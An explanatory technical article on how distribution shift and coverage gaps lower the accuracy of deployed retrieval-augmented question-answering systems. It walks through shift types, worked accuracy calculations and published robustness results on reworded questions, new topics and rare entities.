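# Distribution shift and coverage gaps in deployed question-answering systems

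## Questions a system was built for and questions it receives

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Before release, its developers gather a collection of tuning questions, using some to train parts of the system, some to adjust its settings and the rest to test it. After release, users send deployment questions. The mix of deployment questions may differ from the mix of tuning questions, a difference called distribution shift. In a phrasing shift, users want the same information but ask for it in different words, in a different style or in another variety of the language. In a content shift, they ask about different subjects, or about the same subjects in different proportions.

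A coverage gap is a kind of question that users ask and the system cannot answer well, whatever the cause. A gap can exist from the day of release and do little harm while few people ask that kind of question. If a distribution shift makes those questions more common, the gap can do more harm even though the system has not changed.

### How a question becomes an answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a component called the retriever selects documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The documents come from a knowledge base, the collection from which the system is supposed to take its answers. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes three such systems, one of which used biomedical papers to answer questions. A sample question was "Define pseudotumor cerebri.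 How is it treated?"

Before anyone asks a question, the developers split every document into passages, or chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A database stores the chunks with their embeddings. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into an embedding, and the retriever returns the *k* closest chunks, where the developers set *k*. Some systems then re-rank these chunks and shorten or drop some of them, because a language model accepts only a limited amount of text. The model receives the question with the remaining chunks and writes the answer. In a chat, a language model often rewrites a request such as "Explain this concept further" before retrieval, turning it into a question that makes sense without the earlier conversation.

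Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, express the pipeline as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer | question, knowledge base) = P(selected documents | question) × P(answer | question, selected documents)

The retriever determines the first factor and the language model determines the second. A new kind of question can lower either factor without lowering the other.

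Most retrievers learn from pairs of questions and passages, and those pairs affect which passages they rank as relevant to a new question. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) compared four retrievers on question collections from five domains, including biomedicine, news and Japanese law. Contriever had been trained partly on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, and Spider on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. Retrieval quality was sensitive to the types of entities and the lengths of passages in the training data. BM25, an older method that matches words and is not trained on questions, performed best overall.

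Dua and colleagues trained the language model in the same experiments, a T5-large reader, on Natural Questions and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They added fill-in-the-blank questions because some of the target collections contained them. Developers who use a general-purpose model without further training still tune the system around it. Barnett and colleagues list chunk size, embedding method, retrieval method, context size and prompts among the settings that need calibration. The right chunk size depends on the questions developers expect, since very small chunks make some questions unanswerable and very long ones bring irrelevant text into the answer. Developers also have to guess what people will ask when they choose the documents.

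The test set is the last set of questions used in development, and often the weakest. Developers who index a company's documents frequently have no questions and answers for that application, so they generate artificial ones or run a small pilot. Barnett and colleagues concluded that validating a RAG system is feasible only during operation. Their three case studies are thin evidence for such a general rule, but the difficulty is real because developers cannot sample deployment questions before deployment.

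Evaluators often grade answers with an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or documents in place of a person. In the biomedical case, GPT-4 answered 1,000 questions, an automatic evaluation tool from OpenAI graded the results, and the researchers checked a portion by hand. The tool gave lower grades than the human reviewers, but they were not biomedical experts, so the tool may have been right in some of the disputed cases. An accuracy figure from an LLM judge therefore reflects the judge's errors as well as the system's.

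### What changes when the questions change

Let x stand for a question and y for its correct answer. P(x) is the probability of question x in the tuning collection, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer to x. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between training and use. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this definition is wide enough to include a task in which every correct label has changed to its opposite. It helps to separate three cases, which an online shop's support assistant can illustrate.

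Customers' questions can differ from the ones developers used to tune an assistant, even when the correct answer is the same. For example, the developers tuned it on "How do I return an item?" and a customer types "shoes dont fit what now". This is called covariate shift, because statisticians call an input a covariate. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of answers for a given input, P(y | x), does not.

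**The proportions change.** Customers ask the same kinds of questions as before, but questions about repairs, once rare, now make up a third of the traffic. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) calls this subpopulation shift. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, calls it source component shift and suggests that it may be the most common form of shift. Changing the proportions also changes P(x), so this is also covariate shift as long as each question keeps its correct answer.

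The correct answer to a question can change while the question stays the same. If a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the old answer to "How long do I have to return this?" becomes wrong. This is called concept shift, a change in P(y | x).

These cases can overlap. Suppose private and business customers ask in identical words how long they have to return something, but different return periods apply to them. If business customers grow from a tenth of users to a majority, the answer most likely to be correct changes, although neither return period has changed. Because the system receives only the words, the change in proportions has produced a concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserved the term concept shift for cases where P(x) stays fixed, and thought that simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y | x) were rarer. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*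 (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead assumes that real shifts combine both. The later view is more plausible for a system with a growing user base and ageing documents.

"Covariate shift" and "concept shift" are still the usual names, as the title of *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) illustrates. "Label shift" needs more care, because papers use it in at least three senses:

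- Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, mean that the proportions of the answers, P(y), change while P(x | y) stays fixed. Their example is a pneumonia outbreak. The disease becomes more frequent but looks the same on an X-ray, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was. Storkey's name for this is prior probability shift.
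- Dua and colleagues mean that the inputs match and P(y | x) differs, which most other authors would call concept shift.
- *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) applies the term where P(y) changes and P(y | x) does not. Since P(y) is the sum of P(y | x)P(x) over all inputs, this can happen only if P(x) changes as well, so it is covariate shift seen from the side of the answers.

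Lipton and colleagues estimate the new answer proportions from a model's outputs, without new labels. Their proof assumes that P(x | y) stays fixed and that the set of possible answers is limited. If a developer applied the method to "label shift" in the sense of Dua and colleagues, the proof would not cover the resulting estimate.

### Why a system cannot answer a kind of question

A coverage gap has one of four causes, and each calls for a different repair.

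When the knowledge base lacks the content needed to answer a question, the system should ideally decline, but Barnett and colleagues warn that it may answer anyway if the question is close to the subject of the documents. Under Li and colleagues' strict definition, a knowledge base lacks the content for a question if no selection of its documents would make any language model more likely to answer correctly than it would be without documents. Nobody can compute this in general, because it covers every possible selection of documents, so practical detectors use substitutes such as the similarity between the question and the nearest chunk.

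Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare unanswerable questions are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where nearly every question is answerable.

In other gaps, the content exists but never reaches the language model. The right chunk may rank just below the top *k*, or a later step may drop it after retrieval to save space. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) describes retrieval as the most frequent point of failure in RAG systems.

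The language model may also answer wrongly even when it receives the right chunk. Barnett and colleagues saw this mainly when the surrounding text was noisy or contradictory. They also count an answer as a failure if it ignores the requested format, omits part of the information, or gives the wrong level of detail. For example, the system may give a student only a result when the student needs an explanation.

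Finally, the question type may be absent from the test set, in which case nobody knows whether any of the other three causes applies.

An operator can tell these causes apart by taking one failed question, searching the knowledge base by hand, reading what the retriever returned, and then comparing that text with the answer. Automatically checking whether the answer's words occur in the retrieved text is quicker but unreliable, because a date or a name can turn up in a passage about something else. Dua and colleagues found that the passage did not justify the answer in about 65% of the cases where the retrieved passages contained the answer string. Their retrievers date from 2022 or earlier, but the weakness is in the check itself.

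### From question types to overall accuracy

The effect of a shift on the whole system follows from a short formula. If question type *i* makes up a share *s* of all questions and the system answers a fraction *a* of that type correctly, then

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Suppose that the shop's assistant receives three types of question, with these invented figures:

| Question type | Share in tuning | Share in deployment | Accuracy, familiar phrasing | Accuracy, new phrasing |
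|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 70% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Returns | 25% | 25% | 85% | 75% |
| Repairs | 5% | 35% | 40% | 30% |

On the tuning mix, the assistant scores 0.70 × 95 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.05 × 40 = 89.75%. With the deployment shares and the same accuracies, it scores 0.40 × 95 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.35 × 40 = 73.25%, although no component has changed. If customers also phrase their questions in unfamiliar ways and the accuracies fall to those in the last column, the score falls to 65.25%. Of the 24.5 points lost, 16.5 come from the change in mix and 8 from the phrasing.

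Questions about repairs were a coverage gap from the beginning. When they made up 5% of all questions, errors on them lowered overall accuracy by 3 points, which is easy to overlook in a score near 90%. At 35%, the same error rate lowers it by 21 points. The size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm because the harm depends on which questions become more common. If the 30 percentage points lost by orders had gone to returns instead, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 3 points. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) similarly criticizes much work on shift detection for locating a change in the data without measuring how much it contributes to the change in performance.

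The split between mix and phrasing depends on the order of the calculation, because the new phrasing lowers accuracy more on returns and repairs, whose combined share has grown. If the phrasing is changed first, on the tuning mix, accuracy falls from 89.75% to 83.25%, so phrasing accounts for 6.5 points and the mix for the other 18. Neither order is more correct. Cai and colleagues avoid choosing one by comparing accuracy on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to cases that are common both before and after the shift. Their formula gives each type a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares before and after the shift. Applied to the table, it attributes about 7 points to phrasing and 17.5 to the mix.

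Their method also accepts any grouping of the inputs, such as question type, and separates changes between groups from changes within them. Changes within groups need cautious interpretation because they can have different causes. Accuracy on questions about returns, for example, may fall because customers use new words or because the shop has changed its rules, and the calculation cannot show which. The average can also hide a fall that affects only some customers within a type. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore first tests whether a shift in the inputs or in the outcomes has caused an unacceptable drop in any sufficiently large subgroup, then looks for variables that may explain it.

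If a question type has not been tested, the formula lacks an accuracy value for it. Had the shop's test set contained no repair questions, the assistant would have scored 92.4%. With the deployment shares in the table and familiar phrasing, its accuracy in deployment could have been anywhere from 59.25%, if it got every repair question wrong, to 94.25%, if it got them all right.

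## The same question in different words

In the shop's table, unfamiliar phrasing lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on each type of question. Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than a third of the correct answers, depending on the kind of rewording, the retriever and what the evaluator counts as a correct answer.

### How a rewording reaches the answer

An embedding model splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. Contriever averages these lists to produce one embedding for the whole question, so every token affects the result. A greeting adds tokens that have nothing to do with the subject, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. Both change the question's embedding without changing the embeddings of the passages.

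The retriever then scores each passage by multiplying its embedding with that of the question, number by number, and adding up the products. Let q be the embedding of the original question and q + δ that of the reworded one. Let d be the passage that contains the answer and r a rival passage. The lead of d over r is

before: q·(d − r)

after: q·(d − r) + δ·(d − r)

The right passage d stays ahead of a rival as long as the second line is positive. A large movement δ doesn't change their order if it shifts both scores equally, but a small one can if the two scores were nearly the same. If enough rivals overtake d to push it below rank *k*, the language model doesn't receive d.

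Suppose the shop's returns policy scores 0.62 for "How do I return an item?" and a shoe size guide scores 0.40. For "shoes dont fit what now", the policy might score 0.48 and the guide 0.57. With *k* = 1, the language model would receive only the size guide and explain how to measure a foot.

The reworded question also goes into the language model's prompt, so it can change the answer even when the retrieved passages are the same. Because BM25 matches words, a misspelled name does not match documents that spell it correctly.

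### Losses in retrieval

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on both components using four collections of questions. PopQA and EntityQuestions contain short, regular questions about named people, places and works, while MS MARCO and Natural Questions contain searches that people typed into Bing and Google. For each collection and style, they sampled 5,000 questions, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one with three prompts to make it less formal, harder to read or more polite. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They damaged the grammar either by inserting typos into words with a probability of 20% or by translating the question into Afrikaans and back.

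The two retrievers were Contriever and the newer ModernBERT Embed. Recall at 5, in effect the share of questions for which the top five passages contain the correct answer, fell by about 15% on average. This and the experiment's other losses are relative, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 counts as 15%. The averages below are calculated from the published scores and cover all four collections. The last column gives the fall in correct answers across nine language models that used ModernBERT's passages.

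| Rewrite | Change in length (tokens) | Recall loss, Contriever | Recall loss, ModernBERT | Answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less formal | +13.7 | 21.6% | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Harder to read | +5.2 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| More polite | +7.3 | 6.9% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Typos | 0.0 | 22.2% | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Translated and back | −0.3 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 27.6% |

The worst case was Contriever with informal questions from MS MARCO, where recall fell by 40.41%, from about 0.25 to 0.15. This was an outlier, as Contriever's recall fell by between 11% and 20% on informal questions from the other three collections, and ModernBERT's fell by 15.55% on the same MS MARCO questions. Cao and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT was more robust because its training text was more varied, but they did not test this.

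Politeness reduced recall the least, by 6.48% on average, but the loss varied by dataset. Contriever lost 1.16% on polite questions from Natural Questions and 16.44% on those from MS MARCO. The effect also depended on which model rewrote the questions. With GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of PopQA, informality reduced recall more than politeness did. In a smaller check using Llama-3.1-70B's rewrites of 500 PopQA questions, ModernBERT lost more on the polite versions (14.0%) than on the informal ones (9.7%).

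Most of the lost passages were still in the ranking, but lower down. With typos, Contriever's loss was 22.2% when it returned five passages and 12.0% when it returned a hundred. An operator could therefore recover some of the lost passages by raising *k*, but this would also send the language model more irrelevant text.

### From missed passages to wrong answers

Cao and colleagues passed the top five passages to nine open models from 2024: Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion). When questions were reworded, the share of answers that contained the correct string fell by 16.52% on average. The share that matched it exactly fell by 41.15%, but exact match is a poor measure of correctness here because chattier questions tend to produce longer answers. Polite wording cut exact matches on Natural Questions by 44.57%, but it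 cut the number of answers containing the correct string by less than 5% on average.

The more lenient count, string matching, can mislead too. Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the largest Qwen model's answers as an LLM judge. On PopQA, the two methods gave similar losses for informal questions, 10.68% by string matching and 11.79% by the judge. On MS MARCO, the loss for informal questions was 20.72% by string matching but 4.05% by the judge, and the loss for polite questions was 16.62% and 1.75%, respectively. LLM judges also make mistakes, but gaps this large suggest that many of the MS MARCO answers counted as losses were correct but worded differently. The PopQA losses are better established because the two methods gave similar results.

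The comparison between RAG and language models answering from memory also used PopQA. Across all rewrites and both retrievers, RAG lost 22.53% of its correct answers and the models alone lost 10.78%. Informal wording barely affected the models alone. This supports the view that the retriever is the weaker component, since the same models handled the reworded questions well enough without it. These losses alone don't justify removing the retriever, because each percentage is relative to the system's own starting score, and a system that starts higher can lose a larger share and still answer more questions correctly.

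### What larger models, query expansion and reranking repaired

Convoluted wording hurt larger models less. On the hard-to-read PopQA questions, Qwen 2.5 lost 22.35% with 3 billion parameters and 16.25% with 72 billion. On PopQA questions translated into Afrikaans and back, the smallest Qwen model lost 32.89% and the largest lost 33.68%, so size didn't help. It did help on Natural Questions translated the same way, where the losses were 30.74% and 24.28%. A larger model can make better use of the passages it receives, but it can't get the answer from them if none contains it.

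Query expansion changes the text the retriever uses to search. In one variant, HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that would answer the question, and the retriever looks for real passages close to it. The imaginary passage resembles the documents in style even if the question does not. On PopQA, HyDE raised ModernBERT's recall by 2.61% on average for four of the five kinds of rewrite. It lowered recall by 11% for questions translated into another language and back, and by 5.43% for the original questions. Cao and colleagues concluded that the benefit was insufficient.

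The paper's tables are more favourable to HyDE when the retriever is Contriever. On informal MS MARCO questions, the worst case, HyDE raised recall from 0.15 to 0.26, about what Contriever achieved on the original questions without HyDE. The loss relative to the originals shrank from 40% to about 11%, and on PopQA questions with typos it shrank from 28% to 7%. HyDE therefore seems to help most when the retriever is most sensitive to style. An operator whose retriever is less sensitive may pay for an extra model call and get worse results on ordinary questions.

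Reranking uses a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together, then reorders the candidates. On PopQA, it raised average recall by 16.56% for the rewritten questions and 7.40% for the originals, which narrowed the gap. On MS MARCO with ModernBERT, the gap widened. Reranking raised recall on the original versions of the informal questions from 0.41 to 0.45 but left the informal versions at about 0.35, so the loss grew from 15.55% to about 22%. For hard-to-read questions, it lowered recall slightly, from 0.34 to 0.33. The reranker itself learned from questions in a particular style, that of MS MARCO. It also can't recover a passage the retriever missed.

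### How closely the rewrites resemble users' questions

The design has weaknesses that bias the results in different directions. A language model wrote three of the five kinds of rewrite, and its informal versions were wordy. MS MARCO consists largely of bare search phrases such as "how long can chicken stay good in the fridge". Making such a phrase chatty adds many words, and the 40.41% loss may come from the padding as much as from the tone. Cao and colleagues argue that length does not explain the losses, because questions translated into another language and back became slightly shorter and still did badly. That comparison shows that other changes can also cause a loss, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the thirteen extra tokens.

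Some rewrites changed the question. Translation into Afrikaans and back turned "HMS Blankney" into "HMS Blankey" and "Michael Jack" into "Michael Jacques". Two annotators checked 250 rewrites and judged that 94.67% kept the original answer, but they accepted a name with up to two altered characters. Their sample came from EntityQuestions and Natural Questions, but the largest losses occurred on PopQA and MS MARCO. Altered names therefore probably caused some of the losses from translation, which would explain why HyDE did not reverse them.

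Two other choices may have led the study to understate the losses. The researchers used a separate model to embed the questions and discarded rewrites whose embeddings were too far from the original's. This kept the meaning stable, but it also removed some of the wording most likely to confuse a retriever. The prompt for each language model also contained two solved examples, an ordinary question and the same question in the rewritten style. A deployed model gets no such examples of how its users will write. One of the examples was also faulty, because the rewrite changed Michael Jack to Michael Jackson but kept Jack's birthplace as the answer.

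Rewrites by people avoid some of these problems. For *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had 12 annotators rewrite 600 questions from six collections, producing two rewrites of each question. These rewrites were much shorter than the model-written variants and often dropped words that could have guided a search. A language model also assigned them a lower probability. If deployment questions resemble them, the informal rewrites in *Out of Style* are too long to be realistic. However, the annotators could see the original question, and people who start only with a need for information may write differently.

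### When the system also decides what to search for

Jang and colleagues tested adaptive RAG, in which the system decides as it works whether to search and what to search for. Rewording a question can disturb such a system at more points than it can disturb a fixed pipeline. They compared DRAGIN, which starts a search when the model's next-word probabilities show uncertainty, with Search-o1, which lets the model write its own search queries while it reasons. The language models were Llama-3.1-8B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025.

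On questions that require facts from several documents, Search-o1 with QwQ and BM25 answered 63.4% of the original questions correctly and 50.6% of those with spelling errors. Contriever in place of BM25 did not remove the problem:

| System | Original questions | Rewritten by people | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| DRAGIN, QwQ-32B | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
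| Search-o1, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Search-o1, QwQ-32B | 59.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |

With Search-o1, the human rewrites lowered the larger model's score by 15.8 points and the smaller model's by 8.1, which were 27% and 40% of their starting scores. Whether the larger model is more robust depends on whether an operator cares about the absolute or the relative drop. The models also differ in training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

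In up to 55% of cases, at least one of the two human rewrites changed whether the system searched. An unnecessary search wastes time and money, and a system that skips a search it needs can fail to answer correctly. In the runs with spelling errors, systems skipped a needed search on up to 9.4% of questions.

Each search query depended on what the previous one had returned, so an error could grow over several steps. In one example, the original question asked which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. For both the original and the human version, the system began by searching for the two directors, in nearly identical words. At the third step, it searched for a birth year when given the original, but with the human version it searched for the second director again and retrieved no documents containing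 the evidence it needed. It then searched for a "korean movie director", a detail that isn't in the question, and again failed to find the evidence.

In this example, though, the annotator asked who was born first, so a correct answer would name a director, but the answer key listed a film. If other human rewrites contain similar errors, the accuracy figures count some correct answers as wrong.

Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which short, unusual phrasing makes search queries drift, so the system misses documents and gives wrong answers. The correlations weaken along the chain. The further the search queries drifted from those for the original question, the more the retrieved documents differed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in magnitude (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.35 between drift and missing the necessary documents, and only 0.20 between missing them and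 losing accuracy. The order of events is plausible and matches the example, but the weak correlations at the end of the chain leave much of the lost accuracy unexplained.

### Speech, typing and translation

Sometimes a speech recogniser, keyboard or translation program changes the wording of a question before it reaches the model. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of these changes on four models that are now old, using 1,190 questions and giving each model the passage containing the answer. There was no retriever, so every drop in performance came from how the model processed the question.

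The scores here are F1, which measures the overlap in words with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. BERT scored 84.7 on the clean questions, 67.1 after people had read them aloud to Google's speech recogniser, 80.0 after translation from German and 81.8 after people had retyped them. RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, scored 84.4 on the clean questions and 73.6 on the spoken ones. The two models were nearly equal on clean questions, but RoBERTa was 6.5 points better on spoken questions, the kind a voice assistant receives.

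Speech recognition caused both trivial and serious errors. Removing only the punctuation from the questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, and adding a question mark to the transcripts recovered 6.5. In a sample of 50 questions that BERT answered in writing but not in speech, 14% differed only in punctuation and 28% had become meaningless. One transcript turned "Panthers defense players" into "Santa's defense players", an error that no embedding or language model can be expected to correct. Results were best with synthetic American English and clearly different across four human speakers with different accents, but the recordings also differed in conditions such as background noise.

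Translation lowered BERT's score slightly for German and more for other languages, with the score falling to 71.0 for questions translated from Thai. A native speaker examined 100 questions that BERT answered in English but not after translation from Hindi, and judged that only 30% had kept their original meaning. Some of the others had reversed the roles, so a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced became one about which market had replaced it. If a model answers a mistranslated question like this correctly, the user gets a wrong answer.

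When three people retyped the questions without being able to see their own input, they changed about 9% of the words, and BERT lost 2.8 points. BERT lost 11 points when a program corrupted a quarter of the words. *Out of Style* uses a 20% rate, which is closer to the program's than to the people's, so it probably overstates the harm from careless typing. But retyping a visible question doesn't produce every kind of error. A customer who has never seen a product name written down will misspell it in ways a copyist would not, and the name is often the most important word for retrieval.

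These experiments omit several common kinds of phrasing shift. Cao and colleagues leave dialect, idioms and errors in verb forms or agreement to later work, and the rewrites that Jang and colleagues collected are all in English. Each translated question in *NoiseQA* came from a single language, but a bilingual user may mix two in one sentence. Translation into Afrikaans and back is a poor substitute for any of these, because it produces a translation program's errors rather than the phrasing of people who speak a regional variety or are still learning English.

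## Questions about new topics, rare subjects and recent events

After a content shift, a system may fail to give users the information they want because the developers never tuned it for the topic, the language model's training data contained little about the subject, or the facts have changed.

Suppose the shop begins to sell electric bicycles. Its developers tuned the assistant on questions about clothes and chose a chunk size that suited short policy paragraphs. The bicycle manual lists error codes in long tables, and chunks of that size separate the codes from their column headings. When a customer asks what error 7 means, the language model receives rows of numbers and generates an unsupported answer. The knowledge base contains the correct answer, but nobody noticed that the settings didn't suit the manual because tuning included no questions about bicycles.

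Language models remember less about rare subjects. Many documents on the web mention both Dante and Florence, so a model can often recall where Dante was born. If only two or three documents mention a minor poet and her birthplace, the model has little to learn from. It may give her the birthplace of someone better known, because models tend to mix up rare facts with popular ones, as *RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about rare subjects, points out.

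A fact can also change after developers have finalized the model or knowledge base. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, give the example of the record for Album of the Year wins, which Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared with four each until February 2024. A model whose training data end before then will still report the tie, and so will a system that retrieves an old web page.

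### New passages for an old reading test

Much of the early evidence on unfamiliar topics comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016. Each item is a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer is a stretch of that passage, so there is no retriever. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets from other Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They repeated SQuAD's original procedure, paying workers to read passages and write questions about them. They then tested more than 100 models that others had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

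The original SQuAD test still gave reliable scores for questions of the same kind. On the new Wikipedia set, F1 scores differed from the original ones by only 1.5 points on average. The later, higher-scoring models did not lose more on the new questions than earlier models did, as they should have if years of choosing models by their results on the same SQuAD questions had produced models that suited only those questions.

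On the other three sets, the models lost an average of 3.8 points (New York Times), 14.0 points (Reddit) and 17.4 points (Amazon). The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. They lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, so their loss on Amazon kitchen reviews was only 0.3 points larger. The new questions were still answerable, and most of the models' losses came from weaknesses in the models rather than from harder questions.

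However, the source passages changed along with the questions. Someone who reads a review of a frying pan asks about frying pans, and the model has to find the answer in a reviewer's prose. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar topic from the effect of unfamiliar text. The 17.4-point loss doesn't estimate what happens in a deployed system when users ask about new topics and the knowledge base stays the same. It better fits the case of an operator who adds customer reviews to a knowledge base of formal documents.

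Miller and colleagues also checked whether a change in the mix of questions could explain the drops, using the same kind of calculation as in the shop's table. Grouping the questions by answer type explained only a small fraction of the drops. Grouping them by the reasoning required explained almost none, even though 18.8% of Amazon questions needed world knowledge to match differently worded text, compared with 8.3% of SQuAD questions. Most of the drops therefore came from lower scores within the groups.

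### Why a high test score leaves a gap

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other collections, including trivia, school textbooks and medical articles. Almost every model did worse on the other collections than on SQuAD, but its SQuAD score predicted its scores on them well. Among models adapted in the same way, the relation between the two scores was close to a straight line when both were plotted on a logit scale.

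The logit of a score p is the logarithm of its odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is therefore slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%, which reflects how much harder it is to remove the last errors. A straight line on these axes has the form

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(familiar score)

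If b is 1 and a is negative, the shift divides every model's odds of a correct answer by the same number. Miller and colleagues' Amazon scores come close to this pattern. The last column below is calculated from those scores by treating F1 as if it were the share of correct answers.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Points lost | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
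| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 4.3 |
| Human readers | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Better models lost fewer points, but their odds fell by at least as large a factor. BiDAF's errors less than doubled, from 22.8% to 43.8%, while XLNET-123's nearly tripled, from 5.1% to 14.3%. An operator who measures 95% on the tuning questions and plans for 5% errors may therefore underestimate the error rate by a larger factor than one with a mediocre system. On such a line, the gap closes only at a score of 100%. The prediction is also approximate, since XLNet and XLNET-123 were almost level on SQuAD but 4 points apart on Amazon.

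The main exceptions were models given only a few solved examples in the prompt, or none, which lay well above the line. Most models in the study were instead fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on SQuAD examples. The best model prompted with examples did about as well on the unfamiliar collections as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, the models improved on SQuAD but moved closer to the line. Neither model size nor two training methods designed for robustness made a clear difference.

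These models date from 2022 or earlier. A RAG system built around a general-purpose model resembles the prompted group, so its language model probably loses less performance on a new topic than BERT did. Its retriever may still lose as much, because it was trained on a specific set of question-passage pairs.

### Rare people and things

Reading comprehension tests give the model a passage to read, so they don't measure what it already knows. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched the training data of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained about 10 such documents and more than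 55% when it contained 10,000.

Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents and hardly changed on those that had lost few. Their count of relevant documents is rough, because only about 60% of a sample of those documents contained information relevant to the question.

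*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced the PopQA dataset and measured each subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models from 6 billion parameters up to GPT-3 scored between 15% and 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times BLOOM's size, to do well on rare facts. That estimate assumes training methods stay the same, so it is of little use for judging models built since.

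The effect has nevertheless persisted. *CommonWhy* (2026), a set of questions that combine named entities with everyday cause and effect, uses the same underlying rules for well-known and obscure entities, so that only popularity differs. Every model tested did worse on the obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 600 entities in three popularity groups. DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its claims that were right) rose from 0.37 for the least popular group to 0.48 for the most popular, and its recall (the share of known facts it produced) rose from 0.35 to 0.47. Llama 4 Scout showed no such trend, but its recall was about 0.09 throughout, too low for popularity to make much difference.

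How much this hurts a system depends on its users. The least popular group in *Beyond Questions* contains 62% of the entities, but obscure entities make up a much smaller share of what the general public asks about. A museum's visitors or a regional archive's readers, however, may ask about little else. Page views can also be misleading. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studied entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right encyclopedia entry, and found that sparse data and few language editions predicted a steeper loss than low page views did.

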